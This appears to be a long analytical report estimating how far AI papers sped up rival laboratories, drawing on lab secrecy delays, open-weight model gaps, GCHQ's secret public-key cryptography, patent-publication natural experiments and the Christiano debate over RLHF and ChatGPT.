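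The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI has made more internal records public, including emails from as early as 2015, according to Field in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. In a 2016 email, AI Directory reports, Musk compared DeepMind to the Super Bowl and OpenAI to the Puppy Bowl, a televised football game played by puppies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that Musk brought up Hassabis "many, many times" in the company's early years. The email and the testimony are about rivalry, not the effect of a paper. They still matter for the comparison because OpenAI and DeepMind were rivals before any of the four disputed publications appeared, so a witness who says that GPT-3 started the race is mistaken about the date.

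### Asking better questions

An interviewer can avoid several of these errors by asking about things that happened:

| Question that invites a guess | Question about a decision or a date |
|---|---|
| How much did GPT-3 speed you up? | How many people and chips did the project have in April 2020, and how many in September? |
| Would you have built a large model anyway? | How large a model did the last plan before the paper include, and when was it due? |
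| Did the paper convince your managers? | Who approved the larger run, on what day, and who argued against it? |
| How close were your rivals? | Which of their results had you seen by then, and who told you about them? |

The answers lead to an estimate that other people can check. Suppose a plan from January 2020 scheduled a training run for March 2021, and the laboratory started it in November 2020, four months early. If a delivery of new chips would have allowed a start in January 2021 without the paper, the paper can account for only two of those months. If the old plan was too optimistic, as plans often are, the paper may account for more than four months.

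Dates also help separate the paper from the other things people mean by "GPT-3". If a manager added staff in April 2020, the paper can't have been the cause, although a rumour could have been. If the manager added them after people began showing what they could do with the API, the publicity becomes a more likely explanation.

Interviewers should also talk to people on both sides. The publisher's staff know when they had the result and how much they held back, but only the rival's staff know what changed when they read the publication. Agreement counts for more when the witnesses have different loyalties. Mallaby writes that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, loved the company's respect for engineers, and the former DeepMind employee draws the same contrast between the two laboratories. But they might agree only because both had heard the same popular explanation of OpenAI's success,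 so a document from 2019 would be stronger evidence than a third witness.

Forecasts made before publication avoid hindsight. A laboratory could ask its staff, and a few outsiders bound to secrecy, when they expect another group to reach the same result, and then seal the answers until the paper is out. Cottier had to reconstruct such an expectation for GPT-3 two years later. If the laboratory holds its paper back for a while, it can also check the forecasts against whether another group publishes the result in the meantime, a test that interviews don't allow. The employee who spoke to Shevlane recalled the strain of holding back the GPT-3 paper, because it is "really costly if someone releases their paper" first. Nobody published a comparable model in that time.

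One such outcome proves little, because even staff who put the chance of being beaten at 40% would expect to publish first more often than not. But suppose a laboratory recorded the same forecast for 20 papers that it held back for four months each. If the forecasts were accurate, rivals would publish first in about eight cases. If rivals did so in only one, the staff would be overestimating them, much as the biologists did, and an estimator could correct the staff's later guesses about how soon someone else would have found a result.

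Insider testimony is more useful for technical results than for publicity. Buck and Anders recall that the reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who built it. In October 2022, OpenAI's staff would probably have predicted how soon a rival could build a similar chatbot, but not most of the money and attention that followed ChatGPT's release.

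## What do results that laboratories kept secret reveal?

Most claims that a paper greatly sped up progress assume that rivals did not already have the result and could have learned it only from the paper. Laboratories sometimes keep a result secret for months, and some of the dates when they first had such results have since become public. These dates help to test both assumptions.

Suppose a rival would have found the result through its own research F months after the paper came out, or picked it up from new staff and rumours after L months. Then

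speed-up for that rival = the smaller of F and L

and it is zero if the rival had the result before the paper appeared. With F = 12 and L = 5, the paper saved the rival five months, while an estimator who forgot about leaks would say twelve. The formula treats a leak as being as good as the paper. Rumours usually carry less detail, so in this example the true figure lies between five and twelve months.

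Buck and Anders write that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew Hoffmann's correction to Kaplan's rule before DeepMind published it in 2022, though they give no source. If they are right, the paper did not speed up those two companies. Suppose it saved five months for each laboratory still following Kaplan's rule, and two out of five laboratories already knew the correction. The average gain is then three months, and the gain at the frontier is even smaller if the two that knew were in the lead. The two companies may not have discovered the correction independently, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and could have taken the idea with them.

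### How long did laboratories wait?

Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months. This assumes that testing the model and writing the paper needed about three of the seven months after training, so OpenAI could have published in January 2020. With the same allowance, DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner than it did. The three-month allowance is a guess. If the four months Meta took for OPT-175B are normal, the avoidable delays were three months for GPT-3 and eight for Gopher.

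OpenAI and DeepMind both seem to have delayed publication partly out of caution. The senior OpenAI employee who spoke to Shevlane described the delay as something the company could do about the risks of general AI, but added that a few months "doesn't really count". Irving told Cottier that DeepMind kept Gopher's code, data and parameters private to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier speculates that DeepMind delayed the paper for the same reason.

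OpenAI also published GPT-3 quietly, writing the paper to avoid hype and leaving out the blog post that usually went with its major results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak for about six weeks, until API users began to show what the model could do. An investor who learned of GPT-3 through this publicity was therefore about six weeks behind a researcher who read the paper on the first day.

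Buck and Anders supply two later cases, GPT-4 and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers:

| Model | Existed privately by | Became public | Hidden for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | October 2019 (Cottier's guess) | May 2020 | 7 months |
| Gopher | December 2020 | December 2021 | 12 months |
| GPT-4 | about August 2022 | March 2023 | about 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months |

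Some of this time went into finishing the product. The time for GPT-4 starts at the end of basic training, before OpenAI had tuned the model for users. The time for o1 starts when a project called Q* is known to have existed, and that project may have been very different from the model OpenAI released.

The table is also a poor guide to current practice. Buck and Anders think competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them. Even when Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public, it published test results a month after it began using the model internally. Buck and Anders expect delays to grow again if one company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals.

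### Hidden models and adoption dates

The gap between two public dates differs from the gap between the laboratories' real abilities whenever one of them hid its model for longer:

private gap = public gap + time the leader hid its result − time the follower hid its result

For GPT-3 and Gopher, this gives 19 + 7 − 12 = 14 months, which is the gap between their training dates. Someone who knew only about OpenAI's delay would estimate 26 months.

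A model that a laboratory kept secret can also change who counts as the first to follow a publication. Gopher finished training seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but it was still secret five months later, when the Korean company Naver presented HyperCLOVA. HyperCLOVA was the first model like GPT-3 to be announced, so the public record makes it seem that the field needed twelve months to respond, rather than seven.

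Hidden models also make it hard to interpret the absence of a paper. Cottier considered whether another developer had a similar model almost ready when GPT-3 came out, and held it back to improve it rather than publish second. He thought this less than 50% likely, because the extra work would probably have taken under six months and no such paper appeared in that time. But DeepMind published nothing about Gopher for a year after finishing it. Suppose the chance of such a hidden model was initially 30%. If its developer would certainly have published within six months, the absence of a paper rules the model out. If the developer had only a 50% chance of publishing by then, the absence of a paper lowers the chance of a hidden model to about 18%. This matters because a developer with its own model nearly ready would have gained almost nothing from the GPT-3 paper.

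### When the model is public and the method is not

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, and let anyone download it. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), R1 came out 130 days after a closed model first reached the same score. Several other laboratories also followed o1 within months, some using several times less training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

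A paper on o1's method would probably have saved DeepSeek less than the full 130 days, because some of that time went into training, which a paper doesn't remove. Epoch AI uses a round figure of three months for a new training run. If DeepSeek started on the day o1 came out and needed that long, secrecy delayed it by at most 39 days. If it only had to add reasoning to a model it already had, and that took one month, secrecy delayed it by up to 100 days. If DeepSeek was already working on such a model before September 2024, the 130 days don't measure how long it took to respond to o1.

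The case is weak evidence about papers, because OpenAI kept only part of the result secret. Anyone could see that o1 existed, try it and compare their own model with it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has done something, others know it is possible and try to repeat it. Epoch AI also gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Both cases show how quickly a capable group can find a method when it knows that one exists, but not how long a group with no reason to look would have taken.

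Rumours about Q* circulated for ten months before o1's release, but no rival released a comparable model in that time. Several did so within months of o1's release, which suggests that seeing the model helped them more than the rumours did. There are few such cases, though, and the rivals may have been close to finishing their own versions anyway.

Other evidence suggests that news of a result spreads more easily than its details. Buck often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. Yet he and Anders think the leading companies have, as far as anyone knows, shared little knowledge that was not also public. Cottier points out that an article by the journalist Karen Hao seems to describe OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or early work on it, 11 months before the company announced it. The article mentioned a system trained on images and text with massive computing power. A rival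 could have learned from it what OpenAI was attempting, but not how.

Rumours can also mislead. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of speculation before Anthropic published four papers on cryptography in November 2026. Some people claimed on social media that an AI model had broken RSA, a widely used encryption system. One of the papers did describe a new attack, but it targeted two newer standards, required a quantum computer and posed no immediate threat. A researcher who had acted on the rumour would have spent those two weeks working on the wrong problem.

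Epoch AI reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computation for experiments than for their final training runs. This also suggests that the leaders' methods have not fully reached them, since they could otherwise have skipped many of those experiments. Some of the experiments presumably test the companies' own ideas, though.

### How far behind are open models?

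Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The companies that make such models do not have access to the private methods of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so how far their best models lag behind those companies' models, in time, seems to measure how long a secret lasts.

How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. In September 2026 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete and put the gap at 4.4 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that this agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of four months, and that Mozilla campaigns for open models. The gap is longer on tests of hacking skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found the best open model, GLM-5.3, at the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

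Raschka has the most recent estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. He takes an open model's score on a general index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November 2026. The count rises by one each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind. Other major open models were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind at release.

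These figures show that whatever the leading companies keep secret has seldom put their public models more than about half a year ahead. That fits Mertens and colleagues' finding that computation accounts for most of the performance at the frontier. But the gap doesn't show when, or whether, a particular secret got out, since an open developer can match a score without knowing how the leader achieved it.

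A laboratory can narrow the gap with a leader by training on the answers of the leader's models, a method called distillation. Buck and Anders note that developers of open models have probably used it a lot, so the gap in scores understates how far behind their methods are. Distillation needs little data. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

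A shortage of computation has the opposite effect. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the computation would trail by about ten months even if it knew every method the leader used. A gap of 4.4 months corresponds to a shortfall of only 2.7-fold, so open developers must be making up the remaining factor of nearly four in some other way. Distillation could account for it if Epoch AI is right in its guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several-fold. This calculation is rough because the tenfold figure is for all computation, and the difference in training runs may be smaller. Still, a gap of about four months could mean that open developers know the latest methods but lack chips, or that they use older methods and rely heavily on distillation.

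The gap also depends on release dates, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Suppose Anthropic had its model ready 60 days before release, and the makers of Kimi K3.1 Pro had theirs ready 30 days before release. The private gap would then be 64 + 60 − 30 = 94 days, about 47% longer than the public gap of 64 days.

### A secret that lasted 27 years

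Before public-key cryptography, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. With public-key cryptography, each person publishes a key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps a second, private key that unlocks it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA system in 1977.

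In December 1997 the British intelligence agency GCHQ revealed that its staff had discovered public-key cryptography before researchers outside the agency did. According to the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, Ellis had proposed as early as 1970 that it was possible. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, adds that Cocks described essentially the RSA algorithm in 1973 and that Williamson devised a method very similar to Diffie and Hellman's in 1974.

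| Step | Found at GCHQ | Published by others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A system like RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

These gaps are actual rediscovery delays. GCHQ had the result and published nothing, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Diffie and Hellman did not know of the secret work. The delays of two to six years are far longer than the four months in the races between biologists. A single case can't give an average, but wartime secrecy orders on patents offer a larger sample.

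The case also shows that a private discovery may do nothing for everyone else. If Diffie and Hellman had never published, the public would have had to wait for someone else outside GCHQ to find the idea, even though GCHQ already had it. Ellis explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists want to publish first, while cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible. But AI companies sell what their hidden methods produce, so a secret discovery can advance the frontier, and rivals can learn from the product that the result is possible.

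Schneier argues that GCHQ discovered the mathematics of public-key cryptography without understanding its significance. Armies hand out keys through the chain of command and seldom need to write securely to strangers, so the British did not see their discovery as a solution to the problem of distributing keys. They also did not think of digital signatures, which let a stranger check who sent a message. A paper can therefore speed up even a rival that already has the result, by showing what the result is good for.

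Claims of secret priority need checking because the claimant chooses which documents to release. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* accepted GCHQ's six papers only "if authentic and complete". It also reported that Diffie accepted the claim, which carries weight because he stood to lose credit. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ trio honoured for their work on symmetric cryptography* reports that the engineering institute IEEE later honoured the three men with plaques. AI researchers who say they knew a result before a rival published it seldom produce a dated document.

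### The secrets that nobody has disclosed

Outsiders can measure how long a result stayed secret only after it becomes public. Suppose laboratories made ten discoveries in January 2023, disclosed five after six months and kept the other five secret for five years. Someone who collected cases at the end of 2024 would find only the first five, which stayed secret for an average of six months, while the average for all ten is 33 months. Statisticians can correct for results that are still secret if they know how many there are, but nobody outside the laboratories knows that number.

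A company is also more likely to disclose a secret result once a rival has published it, because it then has little reason to stay silent and some reason to claim that it got there first. GCHQ disclosed its work two decades after academics had published the idea, and the private methods that Buck and Anders list as important are all largely public by now. The known secrets therefore include too many that somebody else rediscovered, which makes rediscovery look faster and publication look less important than they were. There is a smaller bias in the opposite direction, because nobody records minor secrets that leaked within weeks.

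The dates for public-key cryptography may be incomplete. The NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, had sometimes claimed to have developed it independently, and in 1998 Schneier still did not know whether it had. If the NSA did so before 1970, the open discovery came more than six years after the first secret one.

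## What happened when the law changed the date of publication?

GCHQ chose when to reveal its cryptography, and AI laboratories choose when to publish their results. This makes the effect of a publication date hard to measure. If a laboratory publishes its most exciting results at once and holds back the dull ones, the early papers will attract more follow-up work even if the date makes no difference. To isolate the effect of the date, researchers need a natural experiment, an event that changes the date for reasons unrelated to the result. Ochiai and Matsuo had none when they compared AI topics, but patent law has provided two. In 2000 a new US rule made most inventions public sooner. During the Second World War the US government kept thousands of inventions secret and then released nearly all of them together.

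An inventor who applies for a patent has to describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it. If the patent office approves the application, the inventor gets exclusive rights for a limited time in exchange for making the description public.

### The American Inventors Protection Act

Before the new rule, the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, about three and a half years after filing on average, and never published applications that failed. Under the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, the office publishes applications filed on or after 29 November 2000 18 months after filing. Applicants can opt out if they give up patents abroad, but few do. Supporters in Congress argued that secrecy made American researchers repeat work their foreign competitors had already done. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to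 oppose the change, warning that it would harm inventors and slow invention.

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimate that the act brought publication forward by about 1.5 years. Simply comparing patents from before and after the act would mix its effect with that of the dot-com crash. In the working paper that preceded the article, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) therefore compared 316,563 US patents filed between 1998 and 2003 with their "twins", applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office. The European office had always published after 18 months, so the act changed only the American publication date. Because both twins describe the same invention, differences in quality between inventions cancel out. If the American twin gained more than the European one after November 2000, the earlier date is the likely reason.

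| Outcome | Change after the act | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Citations within 5 years of publication | +5.7% | European twins |
| Citations within 10 years of publication | +14.7% | European twins |
| Time from filing to the first, third, fifth and seventh citation | −25% to −29% | European twins |
| Share of applications that inventors abandoned | up to −5.2% | The earlier trend in the US |
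| Research spending at firms with greater exposure to the act | +4% | Firms with less exposure |

The third row comes closest to measuring a speed-up. Before the act, the first patent by another inventor to cite the original was filed 30 to 33 months after it, so a 25% cut is about eight months. When Hegde and colleagues allowed the two patent offices to follow different trends, the cut was 20%, or about six months. The act moved publication about 18 months earlier, so follow-on inventions arrived sooner by only a third to just under half of that time.

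That fraction could be too low or too high. The inventions were already public in Europe, so the American document added only some of the available information, and the full effect of publication could be larger. But examiners add some citations themselves, so a patent filed in month 12 can cite an application published in month 18 even if the patent's inventor never saw it. Some of the eight months may therefore reflect better-informed examiners rather than faster inventors.

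The comparison with Europe works only if American inventors don't learn everything from the European document, and Hegde and colleagues tested this in several ways. With Japanese twins, whose documents few foreigners could read, the time to the first citation fell by 37%. The effect on citations almost disappeared for applications that a single body publishes and passes to national offices under an international treaty. Companies' citations of their own earlier patents showed no consistent rise, as expected, since a company already knows its own work. Earlier publication mattered most where the information had no other way of reaching people.

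*Patents and Knowledge Diffusion* (Baruffaldi and Simeth, 2020) compared inventions filed before and after the law's starting date. An application filed on 28 November 2000 could stay secret until the patent was granted, while one filed a day later became public after 18 months. There is little reason for the two inventions to differ otherwise. The study took 160,232 inventions filed within a year of the starting date, fitted a smooth curve to the citations on each side and measured the jump between the curves at that date. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

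Patents filed just after the law took effect received 12.5% more citations than those filed just before. Publication came 1.13 years sooner on average, including applicants who opted out, so publishing a full year earlier raised citations by about 12.5 / 1.13, or 11%. That figure counts only citations from patents filed after the cited patent was granted, which could have appeared under either rule. Looser counts give 13% and 19%. Applicants who valued secrecy might have rushed to file before the deadline, but the inventions on either side of it had similar numbers of claims and inventors. The jump also remained when Baruffaldi and Simeth compared only patents filed in the month before and the month after.

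Earlier publication mainly helped inventors who were already close to the subject. Publishing a year earlier raised citations from the most similar patents by 9% and had no detectable effect on citations from the least similar ones. The effect was also larger for technologies that a single patent can describe well (15%) than for complex ones described across many patents (9.3%). Large language models seem closer to the complex kind.

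### Less duplicated research

Earlier publication can also stop people from working on something that already exists. In their working paper, Hegde and colleagues found that among US patents in the same technical field, the most similar ones became slightly less alike after the act, while moderately related ones became more alike. We would expect this if inventors borrowed from their neighbours and avoided repeating them. Inventors also abandoned fewer applications than the earlier trend predicted. The abandonment rate had been rising, from an average of 24.7%, and was up to 1.3 percentage points below that trend after the act. This evidence is weaker because the comparison is only with the earlier trend. Hegde and colleagues couldn't use the twin sample, which contains only patents that the US office granted.

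*Early disclosure of invention and reduced duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2019) measured duplication more directly. Patent examiners reject an application if an earlier patent contains the invention or makes it obvious. Lück and colleagues counted how many later applications each patent blocked in this way, using 191,220 US patents with no foreign counterpart. That number fell by roughly a tenth when the act took effect.

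The US rejection records begin in March 2008, more than seven years after the act took effect, so they miss rivals who were working on the same invention at the time. The European records cover the first eight years after each patent's filing and show a larger fall. European examiners cited patents filed in the month before the change as obstacles an average of 0.34 times each, compared with 0.13 times for similar patents filed in the month after. Some of the fall may reflect more careful wording rather than less duplicated research, since applicants who can read a rival's claims can word their own to avoid them.

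Researchers who avoid duplication can use the time for something else. The laureates' fear that early publication would discourage invention doesn't seem to have come true. Hegde and colleagues gave each listed company an exposure score, based on how long patents in its fields used to wait for a grant. Companies whose fields had waited about 16 months longer raised their research spending by 4% relative to the others. If a whole field spent 4% more for a year, the formula for extra money would give about 15 days of progress, or about 7 with diminishing returns. But the comparison shows only that some companies increased their spending more than others, not that total spending rose by 4%.

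### Wartime secrecy orders

A wartime programme instead delayed publication. From July 1940, the US patent office could order applicants to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. It issued about 11,200 orders, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber, and anyone who broke one risked up to two years in prison. On 30 November 1945, the office cancelled almost all the remaining orders.

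In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) compared secret patents with open ones from the same class and year, then looked at how the gap between them changed with the filing date. Most of the secrecy orders ended together, so an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years and one filed in 1945 for only a few months, although officials had considered both worth hiding. Gross needed this variation because officials had picked out the important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same class and year, so a simple comparison would suggest that secrecy makes an invention more influential.

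| Filed in | Extra wait for the patent because of secrecy | Chance that a later patent ever cited it, compared with open patents |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | 6.5 points lower |
| 1941 | 2.3 | 3.9 lower |
| 1942 | 1.3 | 1.7 lower |
| 1943 | 0.8 | 2.1 higher |
| 1944 | 0.4 | 0.4 higher |
| 1945 | 0.2 | 6.4 higher |

In the last column, which covers only companies and inventors without government research contracts, the 1945 patents did about 13 points better than those from 1940. The full sample showed no such pattern, and neither did contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with others working on the war. The method would fail if officials had become stricter over time, so that only the very best inventions were secret by 1945. Gross found no sign of this. Patents that officials considered for secrecy but left open also showed no trend.

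The loss of follow-on inventions seems to have been temporary. Patents filed three or four years after the original were less likely to cite it if it had been kept secret longer, but the gap faded among later patents. Gross calls this a lost generation of follow-on work. In the terms used for AI, the delay had low persistence, at least as measured by citations.

Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. In the 1944 and 1946 editions, about 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents did. By 1949 there was no clear difference. The evidence covers only one company, and the lack of publication may not have been the cause, because the secrecy orders also withheld the patent itself and restricted sales, so an owner had little reason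 to invest.

Little from the secret patents seems to have reached the public before 1945. Gross tracked how often 1,143 new words from wartime patent titles appeared in the text of other patents and in Google's scanned books. Words from secret patents were no more common than the others until 1945, when their use jumped. Printed words can't show what engineers told each other in private.

The patent office still issues secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, though far fewer. Gross reports 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, compared with about one patent in 25 during the war. He cites a study of the 1951 law by de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, who matched secret inventions with similar open ones and found that the secret ones were followed by far fewer follow-on inventions, even after the orders ended. These orders had no common end date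 like the one in 1945, so the result depends on how well the matching removed differences in importance between the secret and open inventions.

### From patents to AI papers

The direction of these effects probably carries over to AI. The studies of the 1999 act used different comparison groups and agreed that earlier publication brings more follow-on work. The wartime evidence, from a period when publication was delayed, is consistent with this for inventors outside the government's research programme. The finding on duplication should carry over too, because AI laboratories also run many of the same experiments in parallel. In Tadepalli's equation, less duplicated effort means a higher value of λ. None of the patent studies estimates λ, but if publication raised it from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, doubling the research effort would raise the pace of progress by 52% instead of 41%.

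If follow-on work in AI behaved as it did with patents, moving by a third to just under half of any change in the publication date, then publishing the GPT-3 paper without the four-month delay that Cottier estimates would have brought the first follow-up forward by about six weeks. But there are good reasons to expect a different fraction in AI, some suggesting a larger one and others a smaller one.

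Some differences would make publication matter more in AI than it does for patents. Readers of an AI paper can use its method without asking permission, whereas a patent lets its owner stop others from using the invention. Baruffaldi and Simeth note that some inventors avoid reading patents because knowing about one makes infringement more serious. Hegde and colleagues also found that research spending rose most in fields where technology changes quickly, as it does in AI.

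Other differences would make earlier publication matter less. Rivals already learn some of a laboratory's results from staff who change jobs and from products that show what is possible. Publishing earlier may add little to this, since the act had little effect on citations to international patent applications, whose contents readers could already get easily. An AI laboratory also can't threaten its staff with a wartime secrecy order, so its secrets probably leak sooner. If a rival is short of chips, earlier publication does little to speed up its next model.

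Patent citations, like paper citations, don't measure time, so we can't tell from a 14.7% rise over ten years when any machine became able to do something new. The averages also mostly reflect ordinary inventions, which makes them a poor guide to the disputed AI papers, since those are among the most influential in their field. In Gross's data, secrecy lowered the chance that a patent would get its first one or two citations, but he could not detect an effect on its chance of getting many.

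The 1999 act also changed the publication date for nearly every applicant at once. Each inventor could read everyone else's work sooner and knew that rivals could do the same, so the 4% rise in research spending reflects a change in the whole system, which a single laboratory doesn't cause by publishing one paper early. Because the act moved dates by a year or two, its results can help estimate what would have happened if a laboratory had published the same paper later, but they are much less useful for estimating what would have happened if it had never published.

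## What are the estimates for RLHF, and what divides them?

This case has no natural experiment, because no law changed the date of OpenAI's papers on RLHF. The most detailed estimates come from an argument between Christiano and one critic. In late January 2023, about two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and readers challenged him in the comments. The main critic, probably the commenter Christiano later calls Oliver, had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. He thought ChatGPT had brought general AI forward by 8–16 weeks. Christiano thought it was 1–4 weeks, and later guessed that his own work had brought it forward by a few days.

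### The argument step by step

Christiano started from the general expectation that safety researchers contribute little to AI progress by accident, because they are a small part of the field, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and extra people working on the same problems add less and less. A commenter objected that progress in capabilities comes more easily than progress in safety. Christiano replied that this raises total progress as well as the accidental contribution, so safety researchers' share stays the same.

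He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn his expectation, and the critic thought RLHF was such a case. They disagreed at every step:

| Step | The critic | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Why ChatGPT succeeded | RLHF was almost the only difference from GPT-3 | Anyone could easily talk to it, and people hadn't noticed how good the models had become |
| The same chatbot without RLHF | Harder to control and likelier to say controversial things | About as successful, if OpenAI had trained it on good dialogues |
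| Who else would have built it | No laboratory focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system | Schulman's team would have done it, or something as good |
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | About $10 billion | At first, "totally unreasonable" |
| Effect of ChatGPT on general AI | 8–16 weeks sooner | 1–4 weeks sooner |

The first step of the critic's argument is too strong, because ChatGPT ran on a newer base model than GPT-3, and Christiano pointed out that models had improved significantly between the two. It is more useful to compare ChatGPT with a free chatbot built on the same newer model but trained by a method other than RLHF.

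The critic left Anthropic out of his claim about other laboratories because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. A system at DeepMind would have raised the same problem, since Irving had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models before he moved to DeepMind. The critic also gave the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT as a year and a half, but it was two and a half years. The longer gap helps his case, because rivals had more time to build an RLHF system and still hadn't.

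But OpenAI had published the method in 2017 and the full recipe for language models in March 2022. If the critic was right about the rivals, they had not acted on published instructions. In that case, the papers did little for them before ChatGPT, and most of the effect he describes came from OpenAI's own use of the research. His argument is about the effect of removing the research programme, and it offers little evidence about the effect of withholding the papers.

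### Ten billion dollars out of what?

The critic thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which together were worth about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities research. Christiano doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised OpenAI's valuation by that much, and asked how much the whole field would invest in 2023. The critic replied that his figure covered the whole industry, mainly Google's internal spending.

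The critic guessed that AI investment in 2023 totalled $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion in new companies and the rest inside companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought that the total varied by about half from year to year, and that products like ChatGPT accounted for half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would then need to account for only 8–20% of that amount to have added $10 billion. Christiano replied that he hadn't realised how broadly the critic was defining AI investment. Ten billion was 2–5% of the critic's total, and Christiano was "probably happy to agree" with that.

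They settled their disagreement over the $10 billion figure without either changing it. Christiano had compared it with a much smaller total.

The larger total is doubtful too. Another commenter calculated that $50 billion at one company would pay for about 55,000 people, at $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment each. Each such company employed roughly 100,000 to 200,000 people, and he doubted that they could spend that much so quickly. He guessed that the major companies would invest a combined $50 billion or so. Adding the critic's $100 billion for new companies gives a total of $150 billion, which makes ChatGPT's share 6.7%.

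Christiano also partly withdrew another objection, that the critic's way of giving credit would make the causes of AI investment add up to far more than 100%. He later noted that variances add up but the sizes of effects don't. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². A commenter gave a simpler example of two founders who would never have started their company alone. Each has a counterfactual effect equal to the whole company, because it wouldn't exist if either were missing. A list of speed-ups for separate publications can therefore add up to more than the total progress even if every entry is correct.

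### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that a 2–5% rise in investment would bring general AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only one year. The formula for extra money, with λ = 0.5, gives 4–9 days for one year, which is close. The one-to-two-week estimate is harder to reproduce, because the formula reaches it with only about two years of extra money and gives 36–90 days for ten years. Christiano didn't show his working, but he named several factors that matter, including how fast investment was already growing and how much of that growth was due to AI's own success. His estimate makes sense if total investment soon grows so much that the extra money matters little, or if most of the early lead disappears.

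His estimate of 1–4 weeks assumes that OpenAI would otherwise not have released ChatGPT at all. It is higher than the figure for money alone, and he agreed that ChatGPT also sped up AI progress in other ways.

The critic thought that this $10 billion would speed up general AI 3–5 times as much per dollar as other money in the field, because much of it would go directly to trying to build general AI. It therefore counts as $30–50 billion, which is 6–25% of his total. At λ = 0.5, that is a speedup of about 1.5–6 weeks for one year. He reached 8–16 weeks by adding a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race, and by assuming that the first money would attract more.

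The multiplier of 3–5 again depends partly on the total. The critic guessed roughly that a dollar spent on AI applications does a tenth as much for general AI as a dollar spent on research aimed at it. Suppose the industry invests $300 billion, of which $60 billion goes into such research. The other $240 billion then counts as $24 billion, and the effective total is $84 billion. Adding $10 billion aimed entirely at general AI raises the effective total by 12% and the full $300 billion by 3.3%, so the multiplier is 3.6. If half of the $10 billion went into applications, the multiplier would be about 2. Supporting a large multiplier therefore requires showing where the new money went, which nobody in the exchange did.

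Christiano instead wanted to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He thought people would have discovered how good language models were anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT. If the discovery adds $10 billion a year to investment, making it four months sooner adds $3.3 billion. That is 0.7–1.7% of a year's investment on the critic's figures, or about 2–6 days of progress before adjusting for diminishing returns.

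GPT-4 might not have had this effect by itself. OpenAI's API had offered a model based on GPT-3.5 since March 2022, and by Christiano's own account the public hadn't noticed how good such models were. GPT-4 might have gone unnoticed as well if OpenAI had sold it only to software developers. For the public to find out in March 2023, OpenAI or a rival would probably have had to release a public chatbot by then.

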